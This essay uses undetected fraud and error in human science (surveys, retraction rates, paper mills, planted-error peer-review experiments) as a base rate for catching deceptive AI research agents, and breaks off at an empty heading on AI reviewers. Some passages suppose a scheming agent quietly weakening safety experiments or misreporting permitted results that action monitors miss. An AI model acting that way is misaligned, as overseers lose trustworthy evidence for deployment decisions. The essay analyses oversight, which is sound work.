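# Undetected fraud and error in human science as a base rate for deceptive AI research

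## The argument from human science, and the terms it uses

Scientists sometimes invent data, alter results or make mistakes, and the checks that science relies on miss some of these faults. Now that AI systems do research too, some people take that record as a guide to how well anyone will be able to supervise them. They use human science as a base rate, meaning a frequency observed in a comparison group that serves as the starting estimate for a new case. The new case is the AI research agent: an AI system that plans and runs experiments and writes up the results with little human help. The inference goes like this:

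1. Human scientists sometimes fabricate results, and they also make honest mistakes.
2. Peer review, replication and the other usual checks catch few of these cases.
3. AI research agents will face similar checks.
4. So much of the deceptive or faulty research that AI agents produce will pass as sound.

The claims about human scientists and the checks on their work are based on decades of surveys, experiments and investigations. The claim that AI agents will face similar checks is a comparison, so it needs evidence about both AI agents and people.

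### Prevalence and detection rate

The argument conflates prevalence with the detection rate, although either can be high while the other is low. Prevalence is the share of papers (or researchers) affected by a fault, whether or not anyone notices. The detection rate is the share of faulty papers that a given check identifies.

Suppose two fields each produce 1,000 papers a year. In Field A, 300 papers are faulty and the checks catch 270 of them, so prevalence is 30% and the detection rate is 90%. In Field B, 10 papers are faulty and the checks catch one, so prevalence is 1% and the detection rate is 10%. Field A's checks are much better, yet they miss 30 faulty papers, while Field B's miss nine. If the checks never flag a sound paper, about 4% of the papers that pass in Field A are faulty (30 of 730), compared with just under 1% in Field B (9 of 999). The detection rate measures how good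 the checks are, but judging how far to trust a paper that has passed them also requires knowing the prevalence.

If prevalence is *p* and the detection rate is *d*, the checks catch a share *p* × *d* of all papers and miss a share *p* × (1 − *d*). A count of exposed cases gives only *p* × *d*. A rate of one exposed paper in a thousand could equally come from Field B, where 1% of papers are faulty and the checks catch 10% of them, or from a field where 10% are faulty and the checks catch 1%.

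Most simple statistics on scientific fraud leave out undetected cases. Fanelli (2009), in *How Many Scientists Fabricate and Falsify Research?*, cites two rates based on cases the US government had confirmed: about one scientist in 100,000 by one method, and one in 10,000 by another. Fanelli argues that all such figures significantly understate the real frequency. Whistleblowers rarely report fabrication, and it is very hard to spot in the data. An accused scientist can also claim to have made an innocent mistake, which is hard to disprove when the falsification was subtle or the original data no longer exist.

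It also matters whether a figure counts people or papers. If every scientist writes fifty papers and one scientist in fifty fakes a single paper, 2% of scientists have committed fraud but only 0.04% of papers are fraudulent (leaving co-authors aside).

To measure a detection rate, a researcher has to know which papers are faulty without relying on the check being tested. They can plant errors in a manuscript and count how many the reviewers find, or examine the raw data behind papers that reviewers have already approved.

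### Four kinds of fault

Institutions define scientific misconduct differently, but according to Fanelli they all include fabrication, falsification and plagiarism. Plagiarism is not relevant to the argument because it does not make the scientific record false. The remaining cases differ in what the researcher did and intended.

Fabrication and falsification are both deliberate attempts to mislead. Fabrication means making up data or results, as when a researcher invents ten of the 40 patients in a drug trial. If all 40 patients are real but the researcher changes the readings of the five who got worse, that is falsification, which means altering data, materials or procedures so that the record misstates what the study found.

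Now suppose the researcher measures eight outcomes, sees an improvement in one, and writes a paper about that one alone. Every number in the paper is accurate, but measuring eight outcomes makes it more likely that at least one will improve by chance, and the reader doesn't see the other seven. This is a questionable research practice, a term for conduct that biases results but falls short of fabrication or falsification. Fanelli places such conduct on a continuum between fraud, bias and simple carelessness, and notes that it can be outside the researcher's conscious control. As early as 1830, the mathematician Charles Babbage described the "cooking" of data, which makes ordinary observations look extremely accurate.

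Finally, the researcher might swap the labels of the drug and placebo groups in a spreadsheet and never notice. This is honest error, a mistake made without intent to mislead, and it does not count as misconduct. But for a doctor who prescribes the drug because of the paper, the result may be just as wrong as if the researcher had invented it.

Intent is hard to establish, even in people. Researchers use the word "scheming" for deliberate cases in AI systems, where the system covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. A scheming agent might deliberately weaken an experiment so that it finds nothing alarming. But an agent can also make up a number without having a hidden objective, so a fabricated result is not by itself evidence of scheming.

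### The usual checks

In peer review, a journal editor sends a manuscript to a few specialists in the field, who advise the editor to accept it, reject it or ask for changes. These reviewers usually judge the finished paper and seldom work through the raw data.

Replication means repeating a study with new data on the same question, and a finding is replicable if the new data give a similar result. A finding is reproducible if the same analysis of the same data gives the same result, and robust if other reasonable analyses of those data give a similar one. The drug trial with ten invented patients could easily pass tests of reproducibility and robustness, because the invented patients are in the data file along with the real ones.

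An audit is an inspection of the underlying records rather than the finished paper. An auditor who asked the hospital for those ten patients' files would find that there were none.

Retraction is the formal withdrawal of a published paper, usually by a public notice from the journal. It records a fault that somebody has already found. Journals retract papers for honest error as well as for fraud.

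AI research agents can leave logs, which record their actions, code, outputs and, where visible, their reasoning. Few human scientists keep this kind of record. With good logs, an auditor can establish provenance, the link between a reported number and the run that produced it. If an agent ran an experiment twenty times and reported the best run, the paper may mention one run while the logs contain all twenty.

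### What AI research agents do now

AI agents already do a substantial part of the research at the companies that build them. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026), Anthropic tries to show the public how much of its research and development its AI model, Claude, carries out. Claude led about 26% of the work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, according to the Chinese technology news site IT之家 (*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026).

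"Led" here refers to a level on the 0-to-5 automation scale that Anthropic used, which comes from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks the technology. An AI system leads a task if it does most of the work from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. At the top of the scale, it works with no human involvement, and Anthropic found no such case in the work it measured. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of that work.

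These are Anthropic's estimates about itself, and AI models did the rating. According to IT之家, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026 and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 types. Claude then looked into how the company carried out each type of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level of automation.

Reuters (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* that about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. An automated system screens every action before an agent takes it, and that month it blocked about one in 47,000. The system looks for dangerous actions, but an agent can misreport the result of a permitted experiment without taking one. A low rate of blocked actions is therefore weak evidence about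 whether the research is right.

METR, an outside evaluation group, estimates that Anthropic now improves its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. Readers also cannot check much of the evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

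Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives an example of the work such agents do. In an April 2026 test, a group of Claude agents worked on the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People may face a version of this problem if AI systems come to outperform them. The strong model does better after training on correct answers than the weak supervisor does on its own, and the aim is to close as much of that gap as possible without using the correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of it in roughly a week. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them, shared findings with one another and tried again, and they closed 97% after 800 cumulative hours and about $18,000 of computing.

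The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result also did not transfer cleanly to models as large as those Anthropic sells.

### Why companies want AI to do safety research

The companies say openly that they want more of this. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says the company now has an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have a full automated AI researcher by March 2028. Part of its stated reason is safety, since an automated AI researcher could also work on safety or on alignment, which is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. If AI development speeds up and safety research stays at human speed, safety research falls behind. OpenAI adds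 that people still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

Some of this work is already under way. Reuters reports that in a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research went to safety, and that the share was 12% for research that AI itself carried out. Anthropic calls these figures conservative because work that served safety and capability in equal measure counted as capability work.

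A missed fault does more harm in some kinds of research than in others. When an agent rewrites a training program to make it faster, timing the program and testing it for correctness soon show whether the agent succeeded. A false claim about a drug may go undiscovered for years and harm patients in the meantime, but other teams can run new trials, and doctors can stop prescribing the drug.

Research meant to show that the next AI system is safe can't be checked by a direct test, because nobody can responsibly give a powerful system the means to do serious damage and wait to see what it does. Researchers instead test the system in artificial settings, study weaker models, and infer from the results how it will behave in use. The company uses those inferences to decide whether to deploy it. If the research is wrongly reassuring, the company may release a dangerous system before anyone catches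 the error (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, 2026). A false alarm would mostly cause delay.

The fault can also spread. Once deployed, the new system may help test its successor, so a wrong verdict on one system weakens the evidence about the next. Having many studies that agree does not necessarily help. Suppose ten studies all find a system safe, and each has a one-in-ten chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. But if copies of one model wrote all ten, the studies may contain correlated errors, which are mistakes that tend to occur together because their sources share a cause, such as the same model weights (the numbers fixed by training that determine how a model behaves). In the extreme case, where a single shared mistake accounts for every error, the chance that all ten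 are wrong is still one in ten.

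## How much fraud scientists admit and how much is retracted

Researchers mostly estimate how much fraud (fabrication or falsification) scientists commit by asking them, and how much is detected by counting retractions. Neither method is accurate, but the estimates of total fraud are far less reliable.

### What scientists admit

The best-known figure, that about 2% of scientists have committed fraud, comes from Fanelli's 2009 meta-analysis. Fanelli gathered 21 surveys, most of them American, that asked scientists about their own conduct or their colleagues'. In the seven surveys with figures on whether respondents had ever fabricated, falsified or modified data or results, between 0.3% and 4.9% said they had. The pooled estimate was 1.97% (95% confidence interval 0.86% to 4.45%). Up to a third of respondents admitted other questionable research practices, such as dropping data points because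 of a gut feeling.

The answers depend heavily on the wording. When Fanelli kept only the questions that used the words "fabrication" or "falsification", the estimate fell to 1.06%. Scientists admitted more often to having "modified" results to improve the outcome than to reporting results they knew to be untrue. Some of those who "modified" results may only have removed noise, while others may have falsified data without thinking of it as falsification.

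A small survey of 70 academics at public universities in Eastern Uganda, *Prevalence and factors associated with research misconduct among faculty*, illustrates how much the measured rate of falsification depends on the definition. Only one person said yes when asked directly whether they had ever falsified data. But the researchers also counted acts such as changing data before or after the analysis, or deciding whether to exclude data after seeing what difference it would make. By that definition, 20% had falsified data.

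Scientists report far more fraud by colleagues than by themselves. In the 12 surveys that asked about colleagues, a pooled 14% of respondents knew of one who had fabricated, falsified or modified data. This is consistent with the 2% who admit doing so themselves. If 2% of scientists have committed fraud, and each respondent knows the work of seven colleagues well enough to notice, the chance of knowing at least one offender is 1 − 0.98⁷, or about 13%.

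The 14% may also be inflated, because several people can report the same incident. One study avoided this by asking a single researcher per department about the previous three years, and 5.2% reported seeing fabrication or falsification. Colleagues can also misjudge what they see. In one study, 24% of the cases that respondents described did not meet the US government's definition of misconduct.

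Fanelli argues that scientists' reports of their own conduct understate fraud, because researchers have a lot to lose by admitting it and no reason to confess to fraud they didn't commit. Among biomedical trainees at the University of California, San Diego, 4.9% said they had modified results in the past, but 81% said they would select, omit or make up data if it helped them get a grant or a publication. The 81% suggests that the 4.9% is too low, but it is not itself an estimate of fraud, because it concerns hypothetical conduct and includes selecting data, which is less serious than making them up.

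Colleagues who notice misconduct often do nothing about it. In the five surveys that included this question, somebody took action in about half of the cases. In the largest, researchers funded by the US National Institutes of Health described 115 cases, some of them plagiarism. They had reported 24% of these themselves, and someone else had reported another 33%. As far as they knew, more than 40% went unreported.

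A newer estimate is somewhat higher. Bradford's *Rising Retraction Rates* cites a 2021 meta-analysis in which 2.9% of scientists admitted misconduct, although that figure includes plagiarism.

### The Dutch survey and randomized response

The highest estimate from a large survey comes from the Netherlands. *Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors* (Gopalakrishna, ter Riet and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey sent to academic researchers from all fields at 22 universities and university medical centres, which 6,813 completed. An estimated 4.3% of researchers had fabricated data or results in the previous three years, 4.2% had falsified them, and 8.3% had done at least one of the two (confidence interval 6.2% to 10.3%). In the life and medical sciences, the estimate for at least one was 10.4%.

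About half of the respondents (51.3%) frequently engaged in at least one of 11 questionable practices, where "frequently" meant a score of 5 or more on a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (always). The most common, at 17.5%, was failing to submit valid negative results for publication, which can mislead other scientists because they see only the experiments that worked. But the list also included poor supervision of junior colleagues and inadequate note-taking, which don't necessarily bias a result, so the survey doesn't show that half of Dutch papers are biased. A later cross-national survey, *Is something rotten in the state of Denmark?*, likewise found that many researchers use questionable practices but few do so systematically.

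The Dutch estimate of fraud may be so high partly because of how the researchers asked. For fabrication and falsification they used randomized response, a technique that conceals individual admissions but still lets researchers estimate the total. In the simplest version, each respondent tosses a coin in private. Those who get heads tick "yes" regardless of the truth, and the rest answer honestly. Nobody can tell from a "yes" whether that person committed fraud or just got heads.

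Suppose 1,000 people take part and 540 tick "yes". About 500 of them will have got heads, so the other 40 or so got tails and answered "yes" honestly. That is about 40 of the 500 who got tails, or 8%. In general, if a share *y* of all respondents tick "yes", the estimated prevalence is 2*y* − 1.

This protection makes the estimate less precise, because the forced answers carry no information. If 6,813 people had answered a direct question and 8.3% had said yes, the margin of error would have been about 0.7 percentage points either way, but the Dutch survey's margin is about two points.

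Randomized response also magnifies small mistakes, so it can understate or overstate fraud. If 25 of the 500 people who got heads are unwilling to tick "yes" to a question about fraud, the count drops to 515 and the estimate falls from 8% to 3%. If instead 25 innocent people who got tails misread the instructions and tick "yes", the estimate rises to 13%.

Gopalakrishna and colleagues chose randomized response because earlier research suggested that it makes people more honest about sensitive subjects, but the evidence is mixed. Höglinger and Jann (2018), in *More is not always better*, had 6,505 online participants play dice games in which they could cheat, then compared what the players admitted with what they had done. Two common versions of randomized response did not reduce misreporting compared with direct questions. Meisters, Hoffmann and Musch (2020), in *Can detailed instructions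 and comprehension checks increase the validity of crosswise model*, studied a related method because earlier work had found that it sometimes counted innocent people as guilty. Neither study tested academics on research fraud, so they show that the Dutch survey could have these problems but not how large they are.

The Dutch numbers do look noisy. The estimated share of researchers who fabricated or falsified data is 8.3%, almost the same as the sum of the separate estimates, 8.5%. People who fabricate data are presumably more likely than others to falsify them too, so the combined share should be well below the sum. In the arts and humanities, the combined estimate (8.4%) is higher than the sum of the estimates for fabrication (0.7%) and falsification (6.1%). That is impossible in a real population, so it must come from estimation error.

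The respondents may also not have been typical. At the institutions that supported the survey, about 21% of the researchers invited took part. People with something to hide may have ignored the invitation, or people who worry about misconduct may have been more likely to answer.

In the survey, researchers who thought reviewers were likely to catch questionable practices were less likely to admit fraud. The odds were more than a third lower for each standard deviation increase in how likely they thought this was. Fear of being caught may deter fraud, or people who have got away with it may have learned that reviewers miss it.

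### Whether one paper in seven is fake

James Heathers, a researcher who investigates suspect papers, considers it naive to ask people who fake research whether they have been dishonest. In September 2024, Heathers posted an alternative estimate online, before peer review, that about one scientific paper in seven is at least partly fake. Retraction Watch, a news site that tracks retractions, reported in *1 in 7 scientific papers is fake, suggests study* that Heathers averaged the results of 12 existing studies, which had used software tools to look for signs of fakery in a total of around 75,000 papers. Heathers also pointed out that the 2% figure was out of date, since its latest data were from 2005.

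Heathers called the work "wildly nonsystematic", and other researchers objected to it. Fanelli told Retraction Watch that it counts papers with some problem as definitely fake and combines studies that measured different things. Gopalakrishna said that fabrication and falsification may be more common in some fields than others, so a single average may not be helpful. An *Editorial Assessment* of the paper reports that all three peer reviewers questioned the accuracy of the estimate, which could be too high or too low.

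Differences between fields can seriously distort any such average. Suppose 20% of papers are fake in one field and 1% in another, and a reviewer finds six studies of each field. The average is 10.5%, but if the second field publishes nine times as many papers, the true share across both is 2.9%. People tend to study fakery where they already suspect it, so an average of the available studies may well be too high. But software can't recognize a skilful fake, which would make the estimate too low.

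Heathers has a point about what to count, because the share of papers that are fake is more useful to someone deciding whether to trust a paper than the share of scientists who have ever faked anything. But this also means that the two figures answer different questions. Pesquisa FAPESP's *Divergent calculations* notes that Heathers drew on studies that used software to find many kinds of problems in papers, while Fanelli drew on surveys about conduct that distorts scientific knowledge.

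### How much journals retract

Retractions are rare. Venturini, Urbinati and colleagues (2026), in *The Retraction Epidemic in Science Across Publishers, Fields, and Countries*, analysed 107 million papers published from 1992 to 2021 and found that journals had retracted about 31,000. For papers published in 2021, the share was 0.12%, or roughly one in 800. They stopped at 2021 because journals take time to retract papers, so later figures would be too low.

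*Mapping Academic Integrity* (2025) found almost the same share in a different database over a longer period. Journals retracted about 49,000 of nearly 42 million articles from 2000 to 2024, or 11.8 per 10,000. The rate varied widely by field. In electrical engineering and computer science it was 34 per 10,000, about ten times the rate in physics.

The share of papers that journals eventually retract has doubled about every 5.6 years, according to Venturini and colleagues. Fraud may have become more common, or people may be looking harder for it. Bradford reports that Ivan Oransky, a co-founder of Retraction Watch, favours the second explanation and compares it with screening for cancer, which seems rarer than it is if doctors don't screen for it. Software can now compare images and text across papers, and more papers are available online. In China the share doubled about every 3.5 years,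 while in the United States it has recently been flat or falling, although Venturini and colleagues could not establish why.

A single publisher's decision can change the number of retractions in a year. Retraction Watch told a US congressional subcommittee in April 2026 that a spike around 2023 came from Wiley retracting 11,000 papers after it bought the publisher Hindawi. Those papers were just as unreliable before Wiley retracted them. Retraction Watch sees the growing retraction rate as a sign of progress, but said that retractions still take too long and don't happen often enough.

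Most retractions involve misconduct. Bradford put the share at 60% as of April 2026, counting plagiarism and other ethical violations as well as fabrication and falsification. *Gender disparities among authors of retracted publications in medical journals*, a study of 131 high-impact journals, found misconduct in 67% of the retractions whose reasons were available.

Official findings of misconduct are rarer still. The US Office of Research Integrity, which oversees misconduct cases in research funded by US public health agencies, reported two cases in 2025, according to a headline on The Scientist's *Retraction Watch* page.

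Venturini and colleagues estimate that the typical delay before a retraction was around two years over the past decade, but the delay varies widely. In the high-impact medical journals the median was four years. Retractions for misconduct often take longer than those for honest error. In research on brain and spinal tumours, for example, *Retractions of publications on central nervous system tumors* found a median of 849 days for misconduct and 212 for error. An author who discovers an honest mistake can report it to the journal, whereas someone who has invented data has a strong reason to deny it.

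Nursing is an exception. In *Analysis of Retractions in Nursing from Publications Between 2000 and 2024*, papers were retracted after an average of 1.4 years for misconduct and 2.3 years for honest error. Much of this difference comes from the mass retractions of 2023, which removed many papers published only the year before.

These delays cover only papers that journals eventually retracted. The averages leave out fraudulent papers that nobody ever exposes, so they make science look quicker at correcting fraud than it is.

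### Paper mills

Much of the recent growth in known fraud comes from paper mills, businesses that mass-produce low-quality or fabricated papers and sell them to people who need publications for their careers. Paper mills accounted for about a fifth of retractions in the health and basic life sciences between 2016 and 2025, according to Bradford.

Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025) compiled a list of 32,786 suspected paper-mill products for *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing*. Investigators typically find such papers by looking for unexpected similarities between articles, such as the same image in supposedly unrelated studies. The number of suspected paper-mill products has been doubling every 1.5 years, compared with every 3.3 years for retracted papers and every 15 years for scientific papers as a whole.

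Journals had retracted 8,589 (28.7%) of the 29,956 suspect papers that Richardson and colleagues could match to a publication database. Extrapolating from current trends, they expect that only about 25% will ever be retracted. This is below the current share, presumably because the number of suspect papers is growing faster than journals are retracting them.

These percentages measure how often journals act on papers that somebody has already flagged, not how often anyone detects fraud. In a separate set of 2,213 papers linked by duplicated images, journals had retracted only 34%, even though the duplication implies that the studies did not take place as described. Much known or suspected fraud therefore stays in the literature.

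Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that they can only count reported fraud, and that experts think the vast majority of paper-mill products remain undetected. The rapid growth could also be partly an illusion, if large-scale fraud has long been common and investigators are only now finding it.

Their data also show that fraud can be spread unevenly across closely related subjects. Richardson and colleagues compared six areas of research on RNA, a molecule that helps cells use their genes. Corrections of ordinary mistakes were about equally common in all six, at 1.5% to 2.5% of papers. But only about 0.1% of papers on the gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9 were retracted, compared with a peak of around 4% for papers on microRNAs (a type of short RNA) and cancer. They conclude that good-faith mistakes are unlikely to explain such a high rate.

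### How frauds come to light

Diederik Stapel, a social psychologist at Tilburg University in the Netherlands, may have fabricated data for as many as 58 published papers, according to *Data-NoMAD* (2025). He often gave colleagues and students finished data sets from experiments that never took place. The papers passed peer review, and co-authors who analysed the data did not realize they were fake. In 2011 three junior researchers in the department became suspicious and told the department head, which meant accusing a powerful senior colleague. The university then opened an investigation. Because the three worked near Stapel, they could see how the data reached the department as well as what the papers said.

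Jan Hendrik Schön, a physicist at Bell Labs in New Jersey, became famous for striking results in electronics, many of them published in leading journals. In 2002 other physicists noticed that graphs from supposedly different experiments were identical, down to the random noise, which is practically never the same in two real experiments. When a committee investigated, Schön could not produce the original data. Outsiders could expose the fraud from the published papers only because he had reused graphs, and they would have found no duplicates if he had generated new noise for each one.

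*PLOS ONE* names the editor who handled each paper, so in 2025 Richardson and colleagues could test whether some editors had accepted more papers that were later retracted than chance would explain. They also looked at who had edited whose submissions and at papers criticized on PubPeer, a website where scientists point out problems in published work. They flagged 45 of the journal's 18,329 editors, who had handled 1.3% of its papers but 30% of the ones it retracted. Of those 45, 25 had also written papers that the journal retracted.

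Between 2020 and 2023, some of the flagged editors, spread across four countries, sent most of their own submissions to one another. The journal has since retracted more than half of the papers this group accepted. Someone reading one of these papers would have had little chance of noticing the pattern. Richardson and colleagues found it only by comparing thousands of papers and their editors, which was possible only because the journal publishes the editors' names.

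Cases like Schön's give a distorted picture of fraud because careless fraud is easier to expose. A fabricator who copies an image, repeats rows of data or invents implausible numbers leaves evidence. *Data-NoMAD* points out that a more sophisticated fabricator might try to avoid leaving any.

Suppose there are 500 careless fraudulent papers and 500 careful ones, and that investigators catch 30% of the careless ones and 2% of the careful ones. They will expose 150 careless frauds and ten careful ones, so careless fraud will make up 94% of the known cases but only half of all fraud. Someone who studied only the known cases would conclude that almost all fraudsters are careless, and that a good search for duplicated images and repeated data would catch most of them.

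An AI research agent that set out to deceive might be careless or careful, and we can learn very little from the exposed human cases about how often anyone would catch a careful one.

### Working out a detection rate

Let *p* be the share of papers that are fraudulent and *r* the share retracted for fraud. If fraud counts as detected only when a journal retracts the paper, the detection rate is *r* ÷ *p*. The share of fraud among the remaining papers is (*p* − *r*) ÷ (1 − *r*). Both formulas assume that journals never retract an honest paper for fraud.

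If 1% of a million papers are fraudulent and journals retract 0.1% of the million for fraud, then journals retract 1,000 of the 10,000 fraudulent papers, a detection rate of 10%. The other 9,000 remain among the 999,000 unretracted papers, so about 0.9% of the papers a reader might rely on are fraudulent.

The 0.1% is a rounded assumption and is probably too high. If journals retract 0.12% of papers and 60% of retractions involve misconduct, about 0.07% of papers are retracted for misconduct, including plagiarism. With that figure, the detection rate would be about 7%.

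The 1% is much more of a guess, so the table keeps the retraction rate at 0.1% and varies the share of fraudulent papers from 0.5% to roughly Heathers's one in seven.

| Assumed share of papers that are fraudulent | Fraudulent papers per million | Share of fraudulent papers retracted | Share of fraud among unretracted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5,000 | 20% | 0.4% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 10% | 0.9% |
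| 4% | 40,000 | 2.5% | 3.9% |
| 14% | 140,000 | 0.7% | 13.9% |

The detection rate falls from 20% to 0.7% even though journals retract the same 1,000 papers in every row. Any estimate of the percentage of fraud that science catches therefore depends mainly on how much fraud is assumed to exist. Better evidence on prevalence has to come from checks that don't depend on prior suspicion, such as John Carlisle's audit of clinical trials.

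The last column is always close to the first because journals retract so few papers that retractions barely affect what remains. If only 0.5% of papers are fraudulent, a reader can trust most of the literature even though journals miss 80% of the fraud.

A retraction also requires someone to notice the fraud and the journal to act. Journals have retracted 28.7% of suspected paper-mill products. If they retract the same share of all papers suspected of fraud, and 10% of all fraudulent papers, then people suspect about 35% of fraudulent papers. The 35% is only illustrative, since journals may treat other kinds of fraud differently. But if it is roughly right, retraction rates understate how often people notice fraud. A company that supervises AI agents could notice a similar share of faulty results and act on all of them.

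The survey results shouldn't go straight into the first column, because they are percentages of researchers, while retraction rates are percentages of papers. The Dutch estimate is that 8.3% of researchers committed fraud within three years. If each researcher is named on six papers in that time, each offender faked just one, and every paper has a single author, then 1.4% of papers are fraudulent. If every paper instead has four authors, the same number of researchers produces a quarter as many papers, and 5.5% are fraudulent, as long as no two offenders worked on the same fraudulent paper. With 0.1% of papers retracted for fraud, the detection rate would be about 7% in the first case and 2% in the second. It would be lower still if the offenders faked several papers each.

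## What peer reviewers catch when errors are planted

Estimating a detection rate from retractions requires a guess at how much fraud exists. An experimenter can avoid that guess by planting a known number of errors in a paper, sending it to reviewers and counting how many they report. If they report three of nine, the detection rate is 33%, however common such errors are in ordinary papers. But the rate depends partly on how hard the experimenter's chosen errors are to spot.

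### The BMJ experiments

The best-known experiment of this kind was run at the *BMJ*, a British medical journal. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004), Schroter, Black and colleagues tested whether training improves reviewers' work. They inserted nine major and five minor errors into each of three published reports of randomized trials (experiments that assign people to groups by chance). They randomly assigned 607 reviewers to a day-long workshop, a self-taught package or no training. The reviewers were meant to review the first paper before the training and the other two after it. Some dropped out, and between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on the failings of peer review.

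Reviewers missed most of the planted errors. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect?* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues report that the average reviewer found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33%. In all three papers, reviewers most often caught biased randomization, where the method of assigning people can make the groups differ from the start. They were especially likely to miss errors about the study's context, such as a poor justification for doing it.

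Training helped a little at first. On the second paper, reviewers who used the self-taught package found 3.14 major errors on average and those who attended the workshop found 2.96, compared with 2.13 for the untrained group. By the third paper, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, looked at ten studies of reviewer training and also concluded that it may slightly improve error detection.

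Only about half of the reviewers approached agreed to take part, and those who dropped out after the first paper had found fewer errors than those who stayed (2.11 against 2.67). Ordinary reviewers may therefore do worse than the study's averages. Participants also knew the papers were part of a study, which could have made them more or less careful.

An earlier *BMJ* experiment suggests that it made little difference whether reviewers thought a paper was an ordinary submission. In *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports* (1998), Godlee, Gale and Martyn introduced eight weaknesses into a paper the journal had already accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two weaknesses each. One group thought the paper was an ordinary submission, and the number of weaknesses found did not differ significantly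 between groups.

Reviewers at another journal did about as well. For *Who reviews the reviewers?* (1998), Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues wrote a fictitious report of a trial in which the drug propranolol relieved migraine, and planted ten major and 13 minor errors in it. They sent it to all the reviewers of *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, and 203 replied. On average, those who made a recommendation found about 34% of the major errors. Sixty-eight percent of the reviewers did not realize that the results failed to support the conclusions.

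### Finding errors and stopping papers

Schroter and colleagues (2004) acknowledge that some reviewers may have stopped looking for the nine planted errors once they had found enough to reject the paper. If so, the number of errors found per reviewer understates how often peer review would keep the paper from being published.

The reviewers' recommendations partly support this. Untrained reviewers found only 24% of the major errors in the second paper, but 76% of these reviewers recommended rejecting it. If two such reviewers judged independently, at least one would recommend rejection about 94% of the time. Among trained reviewers, 92% of the self-taught group and 84% of the workshop group recommended rejection.

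But early stopping can't explain most of the misses. Reviewers who did not recommend rejection had no reason to stop early, yet they found fewer errors than those who did. Schroter and colleagues (2008) report that over 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection had noticed the biased randomization, compared with under 40% of the other reviewers. In the study by Baxt and colleagues, reviewers who recommended rejection found 39% of the major errors, those who asked for revisions found 30%, and those who recommended acceptance found 17%.

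These papers were also unusually bad, which made them easy to reject. Suppose a reviewer has a 29% chance of noticing each major error, independently of the others. The chance of noticing at least one is then 95% in a paper with nine errors. In a paper with one error it is 29%, or about 50% with two independent reviewers. The 95% is too high for the real experiment, because some reviewers were less thorough than others and found very little. Still, the recommendations in these experiments show how often reviewers stop a paper with many serious faults. An otherwise careful paper with one serious fault would get through more often.

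Reviewers are also less critical of results they like. In a 2010 experiment by Emerson, Warme and colleagues, 210 reviewers at two orthopaedics journals received one of two versions of the same trial report. The versions differed only in whether the main finding was positive or showed no difference between treatments. According to *Positive-outcome bias in peer review*, a summary by the European Association of Science Editors, reviewers found more errors in the no-difference version and were less likely to recommend it for publication. They also gave the positive version higher marks for its methods, although the methods sections were identical. Someone who invents data will usually invent a positive result, so reviewers may be less critical of fabricated papers than of the average paper.

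### A flawed paper sent to 304 journals

In 2013 the journalist John Bohannon tested journals instead of individual reviewers. For Science's *Who's Afraid of Peer Review?*, he used a computer program to generate hundreds of versions of a fake paper, each claiming that a molecule from a lichen slows the growth of cancer cells. The listed authors and their institutions did not exist. The caption of the first graph said that higher doses had a stronger effect, but the graph showed the same effect at every dose. The treated cells also received alcohol, which kills cells, and the comparison cells did not.

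Bohannon submitted the paper to 304 open-access journals that charge authors a publication fee. By the time the article went to press, 157 had accepted the paper and 98 had rejected it. The other journals were still considering it or appeared to be defunct.

About 60% of these journals' final decisions came with no sign of peer review. Of the 106 journals that did carry out some kind of review, 70% accepted the paper, and most of the reviews dealt only with layout, formatting and language. Only 36 of the 304 submissions drew any comment on the scientific problems, and editors accepted 16 of those anyway, so here, as with retractions, people noticed faults without always acting on them.

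Bohannon sent nothing to subscription journals, so his experiment had no control group, as the biologist Björn Brembs pointed out at the time. It can't show that open-access journals review papers less carefully than subscription journals do. *The Science Peer Review Sting Where the Fault Lies* makes the same objection, although its author expected open-access journals to do worse in a fair comparison.

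Among publishers that reached a decision in Bohannon's experiment, 82% of those on a well-known blacklist of "predatory" companies accepted the paper, compared with 45% of those in a respected directory of open-access journals. But Bohannon chose one journal per publisher, so a tiny publisher counted as much as a large one, and the overall acceptance rate is a poor guide to the average published paper. The main lesson is that "peer reviewed" can mean anything from careful checking to none.

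### Faults that a reader can't see

In all these experiments, reviewers could have found the faults by reading the paper. Someone who compared Bohannon's graph with its caption would have seen the problem within a minute.

Fabrication need not leave visible errors in a paper. If the drug trial with ten invented patients had a proper method and plausible numbers, even a perfect reader would have no reason to object. Diederik Stapel's reviewers were in much the same position. The detection rate of about 30% therefore applies to visible errors in method and reasoning, and the rate for careful fabrication is probably much lower.

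### AI reviewers

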